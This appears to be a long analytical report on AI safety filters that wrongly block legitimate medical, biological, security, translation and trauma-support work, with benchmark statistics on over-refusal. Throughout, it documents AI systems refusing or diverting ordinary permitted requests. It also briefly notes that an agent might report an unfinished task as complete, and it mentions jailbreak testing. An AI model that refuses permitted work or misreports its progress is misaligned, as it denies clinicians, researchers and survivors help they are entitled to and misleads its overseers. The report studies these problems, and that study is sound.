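An agent usually needs each full reply before it can take the next step, so the total time matters more. Without a filter, an agent making 200 such calls in a row takes about 22 minutes and 40 seconds, excluding the time its tools take. Checks that run while the model writes add about 20 seconds, or 1.5%. Checks that make the model pause add almost four minutes, or 17%. If the account has been flagged and each call needs an additional two-second check (the duration is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't give one), the job takes nearly seven minutes longer.

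Over 200 calls, falling back to a substitute model adds less than a second if the original model declines the first call and the rest go straight to the substitute. It adds about three minutes if the original model declines every call before the substitute answers it.

A block with no fallback can cause a much longer delay. If it stops the agent at step 150 and the integrator has saved no progress, about 17 minutes of work are lost. If each call has an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, and blocked jobs succeed when restarted from the beginning, the average loss across all jobs is about 65 seconds, three times the delay from checks that run while the model writes. All of that loss would fall on roughly one job in ten. An integrator can avoid most of it by saving the agent's progress after each step and setting a fallback for every call.

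## Legitimate work blocked in medicine and biology

The most detailed evidence of how filters hinder medical work comes from the first weeks of Claude Fable 5, when its biology filter was at its broadest. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 6,845 questions from eight medical benchmarks, and the model refused 1,945 of them, or 28%. The paper was published in July, before Anthropic introduced a narrower filter on 7 August.

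### Fable 5 on medical questions

The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5 and two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Each model got each question once, with no system prompt or worked examples. The researchers marked the answers against fixed keys so that the results wouldn't depend on another model's judgement. They counted a response as a refusal rather than a wrong answer if the API reported a refusal or the text matched a list of refusal phrases.

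| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions about a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| RareBench | Naming a rare disease from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
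| PathVQA | Questions about images of tissue samples | 171 | 41.5% |
| VQA-RAD | Questions about medical scans | 179 | None |
| SLAKE | Questions about medical scans | 250 | None |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the four text benchmarks. But Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the questions in SLAKE, where Fable 5 refused none.

Fable 5 answered 1,015 MedQA questions correctly and 36 incorrectly, and refused 222. Its accuracy is 79.7% (1,015 of 1,273) if refusals count as errors, about 15 points below Opus 4.8. Excluding refusals, its accuracy is 96.6% (1,015 of 1,051), slightly above GPT-5's 96.0%. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that Anthropic's newest model knew less medicine than its predecessors.

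On MedQA, the filter mostly blocked questions that the other models could answer, so Fable 5's higher score there does not seem to come from skipping hard questions. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, and all three other models got the same 215 of them right. Even if those 215 include all 36 of Fable 5's wrong answers, all three models correctly answered at least 179 of the questions it refused. PubMedQA is less clear. Fable 5 scored 81.3% on the questions it answered, against 76.6% for the best other model on the full set. But only about 35% of the questions it missed were answered correctly by all the other models, so some of its lead may come from skipping hard questions.

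A fallback could have recovered correct answers to those 179 questions, because Opus 4.8, Anthropic's substitute for blocked requests at the time, answered them correctly. With Opus 4.8 as a fallback, Fable 5 would therefore have scored between 93.8% and 97.2% on MedQA, close to the 95.0% that Opus 4.8 scored alone. The study did not send refused questions to a substitute, and API customers have to set one up themselves. On exam questions like these, an integrator with a fallback would have lost few correct answers, but most of the benefit of paying for the newer model.

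### Basic science and inherited disease

Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science. Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers subjects such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology that students learn before they treat patients, accounted for 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused and 45.1% of those it answered. Those shares imply that it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and about 3% of the rest. On the image questions in MedXpertQA, it refused about 29% of those in basic science and about 4% of the others. Many of the refused image questions described a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as how a drug acts on a receptor or how electrical signals cross the heart.

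A product that helps doctors manage common illnesses would probably have met far fewer blocks than the overall rates imply, while an exam-preparation service would probably have met more. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, suggests that products for schools would also have met more. Fable 5 blocked all 15 of the test's high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology. It also blocked 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With so few questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance. The test is undated, but a block on every school biology question is consistent with the filter as it was before August.

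On RareBench, by contrast, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues had told the model that it was a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist, listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. To test whether the official-sounding role caused the refusals, they sent those 1,115 cases again in plainer words, listing the patient's features and asking for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%).

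Neutral wording helped much more with some diseases than with others. Okonkwo and colleagues give a refusal rate for each of RareBench's four collections of cases. These rates almost certainly describe the second attempt, which used the neutral wording, because they add up to exactly 1,011 refusals among 1,115 cases, though the paper attributes them to the original prompt. On that reading, the neutral wording recovered 42 of 82 cases in the HMS collection, and nearly all the answered cases involved adult-onset autoimmune diseases, such as lupus. In RAMEDIS, the largest collection, it recovered two of 624. The refused cases there mostly involved severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, in which the body cannot break down one of the building blocks of protein.

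Okonkwo and colleagues could not find the cause. They ruled out signs of fatal disease as a trigger, because Fable 5 refused 100% of the cases with such signs and 98.6% of those without. They also found no difference between cases that described a disease mechanism and cases that described how a patient presents (100% against 99.4%). We can learn little from either comparison, because the filter refused nearly every case in both. Symptom lists for metabolic disease may resemble biochemistry, which would connect them to the basic-science questions in the exams. Chance or some finer detail of wording also matters. Fable 5 answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the other.

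Rewording also had little effect on how often older Claude models refused. In May, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested four alternative system prompts on five models for *RefusalBench*, using questions about protein design. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 points. A classifier that runs separately from the model would produce this pattern, because an explanation that persuades the model need not affect the classifier.

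### The August update

Anthropic conceded in its launch post that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes stop harmless requests. It had blocked almost all biology partly because it lacked a finer classifier and partly because it judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. In August it cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and it thought a model like Fable 5 could speed up those programmes.

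Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules for the August update, describing harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic gave no miss rate in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new filter lets through more dangerous requests than the old one.

Anthropic expected most of the improvement in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might explain a symptom, and in biology for students. It also promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. These uses include much of what Okonkwo and colleagues had found blocked.

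The reported 85% fall is in the number of biology-related fallbacks, in Anthropic's own testing across its own products. It doesn't measure the share of harmless biology questions that now get through, or how much the blocked questions mattered. The average can also hide very different results for different customers. Suppose that of every 100 requests the old filter blocked, 90 were everyday questions and ten were professional dual-use work, and that the new filter still blocks all ten. An 85% fall leaves 15 blocks, so blocked everyday questions fall from 90 to five, or by 94%, while a company that designs drugs sees no fall in blocks on its dual-use work.

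In September, Anthropic described the same figure more narrowly, as a fall in how often the filter blocked harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is right, the fall across all biology requests was probably smaller. If the 85% reduction applied equally to both benchmarks, refusals would drop from 17.4% to about 2.6% on MedQA and from 99.4% to about 15% on RareBench. It may not apply equally, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of either test on the new filter.

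Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because the new filter still diverted queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Its successor, Fable 5.1, still sent life-sciences research to Opus models in September. The current version, Fable 5.2, also diverts many biology queries, although Anthropic lets affected researchers apply for looser filters.

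Some evidence supports caution about professionals. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, reported such misuse in September. The report supports Anthropic's belief that some dangerous users have scientific training, but it does little to justify blocking a licensing exam.

### Tests that found few refusals

Fable 5 refused far less often in mental health. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected, with clinicians' help, the 610 mental health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's published set of 5,000 health conversations. They collected one reply to each from 20 models. Fable 5 refused three (0.5%) and Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%). Each refusal was an empty reply, and the reply was empty again when the researchers retried. The other 18 models refused none.

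Flathers and colleagues published in August but didn't say when they ran the models, so they may have tested Fable 5 with either the old filter or the new one. If they used the old one, that filter must have let through most mental health questions. If they used the new one, the low refusal rate could also reflect the update. All three of Fable 5's refusals concerned the biological markers, mechanisms and prevalence of diseases such as Alzheimer's, which fits the pattern in the exam questions.

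Opus 5's refusals barely changed its score, but they may matter more to a clinic. They clustered in questions about psychiatric medication and in requests about a patient's care written from a clinician's point of view. A psychiatric practice would send many of both, so Opus 5 could refuse well over 1.6% of its requests.

Other companies' models rarely refuse medical questions either. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) tested four of them on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused two of the 3,600 questions, or 0.06%. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini refused one, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o had the highest rate, 0.44%, because it refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Developers of medical products for African languages may therefore see more refusals than an English test would predict.

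The team also published in August, but the date of Anthropic's update does not matter here because they did not test Fable 5. They tested two other Claude models on the multiple-choice part of the study but did not count refusals there. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it declined outright and offered nothing useful. So HealMed shows that a hosted model can answer general medical questions almost without refusals, but it is not evidence against Okonkwo and colleagues' findings about Fable 5.

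### Laboratory biology

Filters were blocking laboratory work before Fable 5 existed. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents, some in two agent programs, for 16 combinations in all. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task asked for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which an antivenom developer might want. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file showed that it was a toxin.

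The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused the most in both sets. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues published in July and did not test Fable 5, so the August update does not affect their results.

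These rates are much higher than a typical laboratory would see. Wintermute and colleagues chose many routine tasks for their alarming words, such as "pathogen", and they do not regard the tasks as perfectly safe. Still, Opus 4.8 had refused almost none of Okonkwo and colleagues' text questions. Anthropic's filters on older models already blocked much research biology, and with Fable 5 the blocking spread to ordinary medicine.

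Weidener and colleagues' May test, run before Fable 5's release, put the same 141 protein-design questions to 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. But Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused most often. A laboratory that leaves a strict provider may have to try several models to find one that will do its work.

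Particular words seem to trigger many of these blocks. After publishing the benchmark with Wintermute and colleagues, the software company LatchBio tested six freely available classifiers on 73 of the benchmark's tasks. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76%, but also flagged 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the hazards. Four of the six classifiers blocked an Ebola test, and five blocked a project to control malaria by altering mosquito genes. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria project as sexual content.

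LatchBio's method is good enough to show that screening a request's text does a poor job of separating the benchmark's harmless tasks from its dangerous ones. LatchBio ran each classifier three times on every task, took the majority verdict, and gave a biosecurity policy to the two classifiers that could accept one. But the sample is small, and some of the classifiers weren't designed to judge biology. The benchmark also puts alarming words in harmless tasks and keeps them out of dangerous ones, so any filter that relies on vocabulary will do badly. The results are weak evidence about Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters, which may also check the answer or the model's internal activity.

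It seems possible to distinguish high-risk requests from harmless ones more accurately when the questions are simpler. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests and 144 harmless ones. The Beam model refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate, with only a small loss of accuracy on the harmless ones. It still let through more than a third of the high-risk requests, which a provider worried about catastrophe would not accept.

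### What a block costs a clinic, a school or a laboratory

A student whose question is blocked can open a textbook or ask another chatbot, and loses a minute or two. But if a filter blocks every school biology question, a company that sells biology tutoring can't use the model for that subject at all. The company can at least discover this in an afternoon and send biology questions to another model.

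A clinical product is harder to fix. A hospital tool that suggests diagnoses for sick infants, if built on Fable 5 in July without a fallback, would have returned nothing for almost every case like those in RareBench. With Opus 4.8 as the fallback, it would have ranked the correct disease first in about 27% of cases and included it in the list of ten in about 57%. Fable 5 might have done better, since it ranked the correct disease first in 39% of the 104 cases it answered after the change of wording. But those cases may have been easier than the rest, so the size of the loss in accuracy is unknown.

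In medicine, falling back to a substitute model also carries a risk that an outright refusal does not. A doctor who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, but a doctor who isn't told about the switch may trust the substitute's answer as much as one from the model the hospital tested. An integrator would have to test both models and tell the doctor which one had answered.

Refusals hurt laboratories most when an agent runs a series of dependent steps, because one refusal at any step ends the run. Weidener and colleagues describe pipelines in which a language model predicts a protein's structure, designs a new one and then simulates it, using a different tool for each step.

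There is little evidence of real losses outside benchmarks. The Next Web named no clinic or laboratory in its report of interrupted Fable 5 sessions. Weidener and colleagues write that they saw one provider refuse routine research requests that another answered well the same week. Flathers and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to sort the 5,000 conversations for their mental-health test, and it repeatedly refused to classify a question about preventing anthrax infection during an outbreak in rural Mongolia. They sent the question to human reviewers instead, which may have taken a few minutes.

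There appears to be no documented case of a patient harmed because a filter blocked a medical request. This is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred, since a hospital has little reason to publicise such an event and may not know that a filter caused it. But there may also have been no harm to report, because a developer who found during testing that Fable 5 refused nearly every rare-disease case would probably have chosen another model before any patient depended on the product.

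## Legitimate work blocked in security research

People who defend computer networks handle much of the same material as attackers. They read malicious code to find out what it does and retrace the commands an intruder typed. They also run exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, to check that a repair has worked. A filter that examines only the text has little information to distinguish defenders from attackers.

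### Why a malware alert resembles an attack

Suppose antivirus software reports a suspicious script on an accountant's laptop. A security analyst pastes the alert and the script into an AI tool and asks whether the warning is real, what the script does and which other computers to check. Several parts of this harmless exchange could trigger a classifier.

| Part of the exchange | Why the analyst needs it | What it resembles |
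|---|---|---|
| A script with scrambled commands | To learn what the commands do | Hiding code from antivirus software |
| The address of a server the script contacts | To find other infected computers | Controlling infected computers remotely |
| A question about how the script survives a restart | To remove it completely | Keeping a foothold in someone else's network |
| An answer with the script unscrambled and explained | To judge the damage | Writing or repairing malware |

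Anthropic has not published the features its classifiers respond to, but in July 2026 it issued a list of activities it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block, which includes everything in the right-hand column. The list sorts security work into four categories. Anthropic prohibits some activities outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Anthropic accepts that professionals do this work daily, but says it will block such work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it trusts.

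The "low-risk dual use" category includes scanning publicly reachable systems. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of its safety margin. The benign category covers analyzing logs, responding to break-ins and analyzing how malware works. Under Anthropic's rules, blocking the analyst's request would be an error.

### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, examined replies from three models released in 2024. They treated every refusal as help denied to a legitimate user, because the students had permission to defend the systems.

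| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| With a security-sensitive word / without one | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation / without one | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| System hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
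| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

A program identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't help", "against my guidelines" and "potentially malicious". A helpful explanation of a suspicious file could easily contain the last phrase, so this method may overstate the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular.

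Three of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand. They found refusals in 35% of them, while the program found refusals in 50%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, so the program wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 replies it counted as refusals and missed five actual refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits.

That conclusion is doubtful for the overall rate. A random sample of 200 replies would have contained about 24 flagged ones, but this sample had 100, so it must have been weighted towards them. If the program made errors at the same rates across the full set, about 189 of its 291 flagged replies were real refusals, and it missed about 105 others. The overall refusal rate would then be 12.3%, almost the same as the published figure. But the errors may not cancel out within each task, so the rates for hardening and malware analysis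 are less certain.

Models refused requests containing any of 11 security-sensitive words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", 2.72 times as often as other requests. The two groups contained different requests, and students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues call the groups equivalent in meaning.

The listed words also account for few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained one, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refused requests contained none. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Given one refused and one answered request, their predictor ranked the refused one as more likely to be refused about 83% of the time. A predictor that used only the listed words and signs of authorisation was right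 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models probably reacted to the subject and phrasing of a request as a whole, so avoiding a few alarming words would not have helped most students.

### Saying "I am authorised"

The models more often refused students' requests that mentioned permission or a defensive role. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such statements may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models had learned to associate them with jailbreaks because attackers often pretend to be authorised. The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for requests that contained both a sign of authorisation and a listed word, but the other published rates imply that there were only about ten of these. The researchers also defined authorisation loosely, counting phrases such as "our network" as well as "authorized" and "blue team", a common name for defenders.

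In a second test, which gives better evidence, the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the signs of authorisation while keeping the technical task. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer a request it refused a moment earlier. The paper reports no comparison in which the researchers sent the original wording again.

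One of the reworded requests asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student wanted it for training, but an attacker would want the same tool. Refusing the request may have been a mistake in this competition but still a sensible policy for a model with millions of users.

Newer models may treat claims of authorisation differently. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, and treats this as a weakness. Training a model to believe such claims helps honest defenders, but it also helps anyone willing to lie.

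The study measured how often models refused requests, not how often classifiers blocked them, so customers cannot use the 12.2% rate to estimate how often Fable's filters will interrupt security work. Llama's refusals show that switching to an open-weight model would not have removed every obstacle, because training can make a model refuse wherever it runs.

Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to hurt autonomous agents more than people, because an agent may be unable to rephrase a request and might report an unfinished task as complete. They did not test agents. They also describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but give no result, so it is unclear whether the refusals lowered any team's score.

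### Complaints about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

Blocked requests became a common complaint in April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with stricter filters than Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes more than 30 reports on GitHub that month. Users of the coding tool Claude Code said the filter had blocked ordinary software development, cybersecurity teaching materials and even prompts in Russian. Some customers had an exemption for security work but said it did not work when they used the API.

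The blocks also caused trouble for integrators such as Cursor, a code editor that runs on several providers' models. In a thread on its forum titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor replied that the error came from Anthropic and that many other users were getting false positives on legitimate code. The only immediate remedy it could offer was to try another model. OpenAI had received similar complaints in February, when some users of GPT-5.3-Codex reported cybersecurity flags on tasks as ordinary as restarting a program on their own computer.

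Security professionals reported similar problems when Fable 5 appeared in June. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to a weaker model. SecurityBrief US quoted a practitioner whose team had often triggered this fallback with terms such as "impact analysis" and "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw.

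Programmers who did no security work had trouble too. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, developers reported that Fable 5 switched to the older Opus model even when asked to look for unused lines of code. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could cause a block or a switch to Opus. In the programming language Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that marks code where some memory checks are relaxed. A "hook" is a place where programmers attach their own code to an existing program. Programmers writing low-level software in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be the worst affected. Such software often manipulates memory directly, as many exploits do.

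Anthropic's July list classes incident response and debugging as benign, so the blocks that Lee and many of the programmers described were errors even by Anthropic's definition. A penetration tester whose request was blocked ran into a deliberate restriction, which a more accurate classifier would have enforced more reliably.

### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

The GitHub reports do not show how many legitimate requests the filter examined or how many of them it blocked. Most people who are blocked probably never report it, and a few may report the same fault several times.

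Thirty complaints in a month could come from error rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. If one wrongful block in ten led to a complaint, and customers sent 10 million legitimate requests, there were 300 wrongful blocks and the error rate was 0.003%. If only one in 1,000 led to a complaint, and customers sent one million legitimate requests, there were 30,000 wrongful blocks and the error rate was 3%.

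A rise in complaints is also hard to interpret, because more people may have started using the product. The reports are more useful as descriptions of specific faults. One reproducible case is enough to show that an approved exemption fails through the API, and the reply on Cursor's forum makes it unlikely that the problem was limited to a few badly configured accounts.

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, covered every fallback, including correct ones (The Hacker News, 2026). It therefore does not show how often legitimate requests were blocked, although the practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it to mean that about 5% of them were.

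The Hacker News also reported a test in which an outside organisation sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none, even when the testers used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Single messages are an easier test than a long operation split into harmless-looking steps, but the result suggests that the broad filters protected against casual misuse.

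### What improved with Fable 5.1

In September, Anthropic reported a 60% drop in cybersecurity false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated the figure. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Under the July rules, Anthropic had tried to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, so defenders lost its help where it was most valuable.

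Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies usually ship to customers. It reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often do not, though it concedes that some people search binaries for harmless reasons. The distinction is sensible but imperfect, since a hospital that buys a closed-source program has only the binary and may have good reason to check it.

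The filter also blocked less of the work that had always been permitted. Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions from a sample of security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The new classifiers also reached the maximum score on Anthropic's set of harmful examples, which suggests that loosening the filter did not weaken protection.

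The 60% figure may not apply to a given customer's work. A language model labeled which sessions were defensive, and it could make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. The sample may also contain too little of the work that earlier filters had driven away. The average could also come largely from the policy change. If source-code searches made up 40% of the old false positives and all of those disappeared, false positives on other work fell by only a third.

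Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about a further 60% in November. The two reductions can't be multiplied to estimate how much of the original problem remains, because the September figure counts false positives and the November figure counts all blocks.

### What security teams lose when a request falls back

Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. How much this matters depends on the task. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 to find an unknown flaw in open-source programs and build an exploit for it. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw that at least crashed the program in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, the weaker model, did so in 79.4%.

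Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at building complete exploits, however. In a test on known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Anthropic ran the Mythos tests with safeguards off, and the older Opus 4.8 may do worse than Opus 5. An authorised tester who has to prove that a flaw is dangerous therefore loses a lot of capability when the stronger model is unavailable. Anthropic's reason for the block is that it also denies attackers this capability.

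### What general users may do now

The table combines the October 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with the restrictions on individual Fable models. It applies to customers without special approval.

| Task | Current position |
|---|---|
| Reviewing code for security problems and planning for likely attacks | Permitted |
| Repairing known flaws | Permitted |
| Finding flaws in one's own source code | Permitted |
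| Sorting security alerts | Permitted |
| Analysing malware | Classifiers may interrupt |
| Confirming that a flaw can be exploited | Classifiers may interrupt |
| Finding flaws in compiled binaries | Blocked on Fable 5.1 |
| Penetration testing and writing exploits | Blocked on Fable 5.2 |

Professionals can apply for looser limits through Anthropic's verification programme. OpenAI also offers approved organisations a specialised model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a system that finds flaws and checks whether attackers could exploit them.

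"Permitted" means that Anthropic does not intend to block the work, but it can still be blocked by mistake. In July, Anthropic described taking malware apart as benign, but by October it was warning that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advising professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification. Either the classifiers still make many errors on this work or Anthropic has become more cautious about it.

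The analyst investigating the accountant's laptop may be blocked partway through the conversation. Anyone may use the tool to sort alerts, so the analyst can ask whether the alert is real. But asking what the script does counts as malware analysis, and the tool may refuse to answer, as commercial models did when Hugging Face was investigating its break-in.

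## Blocked fiction, translation and accounts of abuse

A detective novel may describe a murder in detail, and a rape survivor's statement to the police has to describe the crime. Both contain words a filter looks for, but neither encourages anyone to do what it describes. A human reader knows this from the rest of the book or the purpose of the document, but a filter may see only a page or a single sentence.

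### A war memoir, one sentence at a time

*LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) tested this on the 1724 memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war who spent 11 years in Austria. A program sent the text's 755 sentences to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one at a time and retried those that failed. After two attempts, 174 (23%) were still untranslated. Ottoman Turkish is an extinct language with few digital texts, which might have confused the filter, so Tekgürler repeated the test with a published German translation. Gemini left 19% of that version untranslated, so the memoir's contents probably mattered more than its language.

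The filter flagged about three-quarters of the blocked Ottoman sentences for harassment, alone or with another category, although Osman Agha was reporting what he had seen and suffered. One blocked sentence describes Austrian officers shooting some of their own soldiers to stop them from murdering Muslims. Another, which describes a beating, a pair of shackles and a blacksmith's workshop, triggered all four of the filter's categories, including sexual content. The Ottoman word for a workshop, *kerhâne*, means a brothel in modern Turkish. The filter misclassified the sentence, although Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge" with the filters off.

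Ordinary text rarely causes this much trouble. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that in a general test of two older models, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations and PaLM 2 for 0.12%. Even in that test the results were inconsistent. An English sentence about an apartment exploding was translated into Polish but triggered the filter when the target language was Czech. A translation company that relied on such averages would be badly prepared for a war memoir. It might also fail to notice the blocked sentences, because a program that skips errors can leave them missing from a long document.

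Filters also miss harmful requests presented as fiction. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that one classifier's false positives came mainly from alarming words in harmless contexts, while its misses were mainly jailbreaks and harmful requests wrapped in elaborate stories. A filter that allowed anything framed as fiction would therefore be easy to evade. Lists of banned words ignore context altogether, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they suppress sex education and harmless mentions of body parts.

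### What a Gemini developer can switch off

Google lets developers adjust some, but not all, of Gemini's filtering. The table combines information from Google's *Safety settings* and *Understand and configure safety settings*.

| Layer | What it covers | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks | Full. They are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models |
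| Built-in protections | Severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | None |
| The model's own refusals | Whatever the model has learned to decline | None through the safety settings, though the wording of a request may help |

Google suggests that someone writing video game dialogue might set the adjustable filters to permit more content rated as dangerous. The API's filters block text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so a sentence about a robot punching someone may score higher than one about a robot slashing someone.

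When a built-in filter stops a prompt, the API returns the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT, and changing the settings does not lift the block. Google's *Safety and content filters* says the code usually means suspected child sexual abuse material.

The memoir test used a model with its adjustable filters on, so 23% probably overstates what a translator would lose on a current Gemini model with default settings. But Tekgürler also found text that Gemini 1.5 would not translate even with the filters off. One passage had sexual content and gave a girl's age as fifteen. Gemini translated it once Tekgürler changed the age to twenty. Gemini also declined to translate a one-sentence test statement in which a fifteen-year-old said she had been sexually assaulted.

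Google has good reasons to set a limit that developers can't turn off. Sexual material about children is harmful whether or not its author calls it fiction, and if every developer could turn the filter off, so could people who want to produce such material. Google also has to worry about what its filters miss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1157* records that in spring 2025 a journalist reportedly got past Gemini's protections for teenagers, using an account registered to a fictitious child. These reasons justify caution about the memoir's bedroom scene, but they are much weaker for the girl's statement, which reports a crime and which a police officer or doctor might urgently need to read.

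### Software for survivors of sexual violence

Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, built software that turns survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for police, lawyers or therapists. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reported that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Darcy said this version refused to process accounts of sexual violence, and even to give general mental health support, although his settings allowed such material.

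The developer's post on Google's forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, says that the app had its own filters, which survivors could choose to turn off. After the update, people telling their stories got refusals such as "I can't help with that", or empty boilerplate. The developer had met with Google staff several times and was arranging a five-figure monthly contract. Darcy told reporters that some users had got stuck in the middle of intake interviews with clients. He also said that a second app, InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, now told users that their experiences were too explicit.

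According to Techzine, Google confirmed it knew of the report but did not explain the cause. One person on the forum replied that the preview was meant for testing, not live products, which is a fair criticism of building a service for vulnerable people on a preview. But another developer said Google had silently redirected requests for the previous preview to the new one, so Darcy may not have been able to stay on the version that worked.

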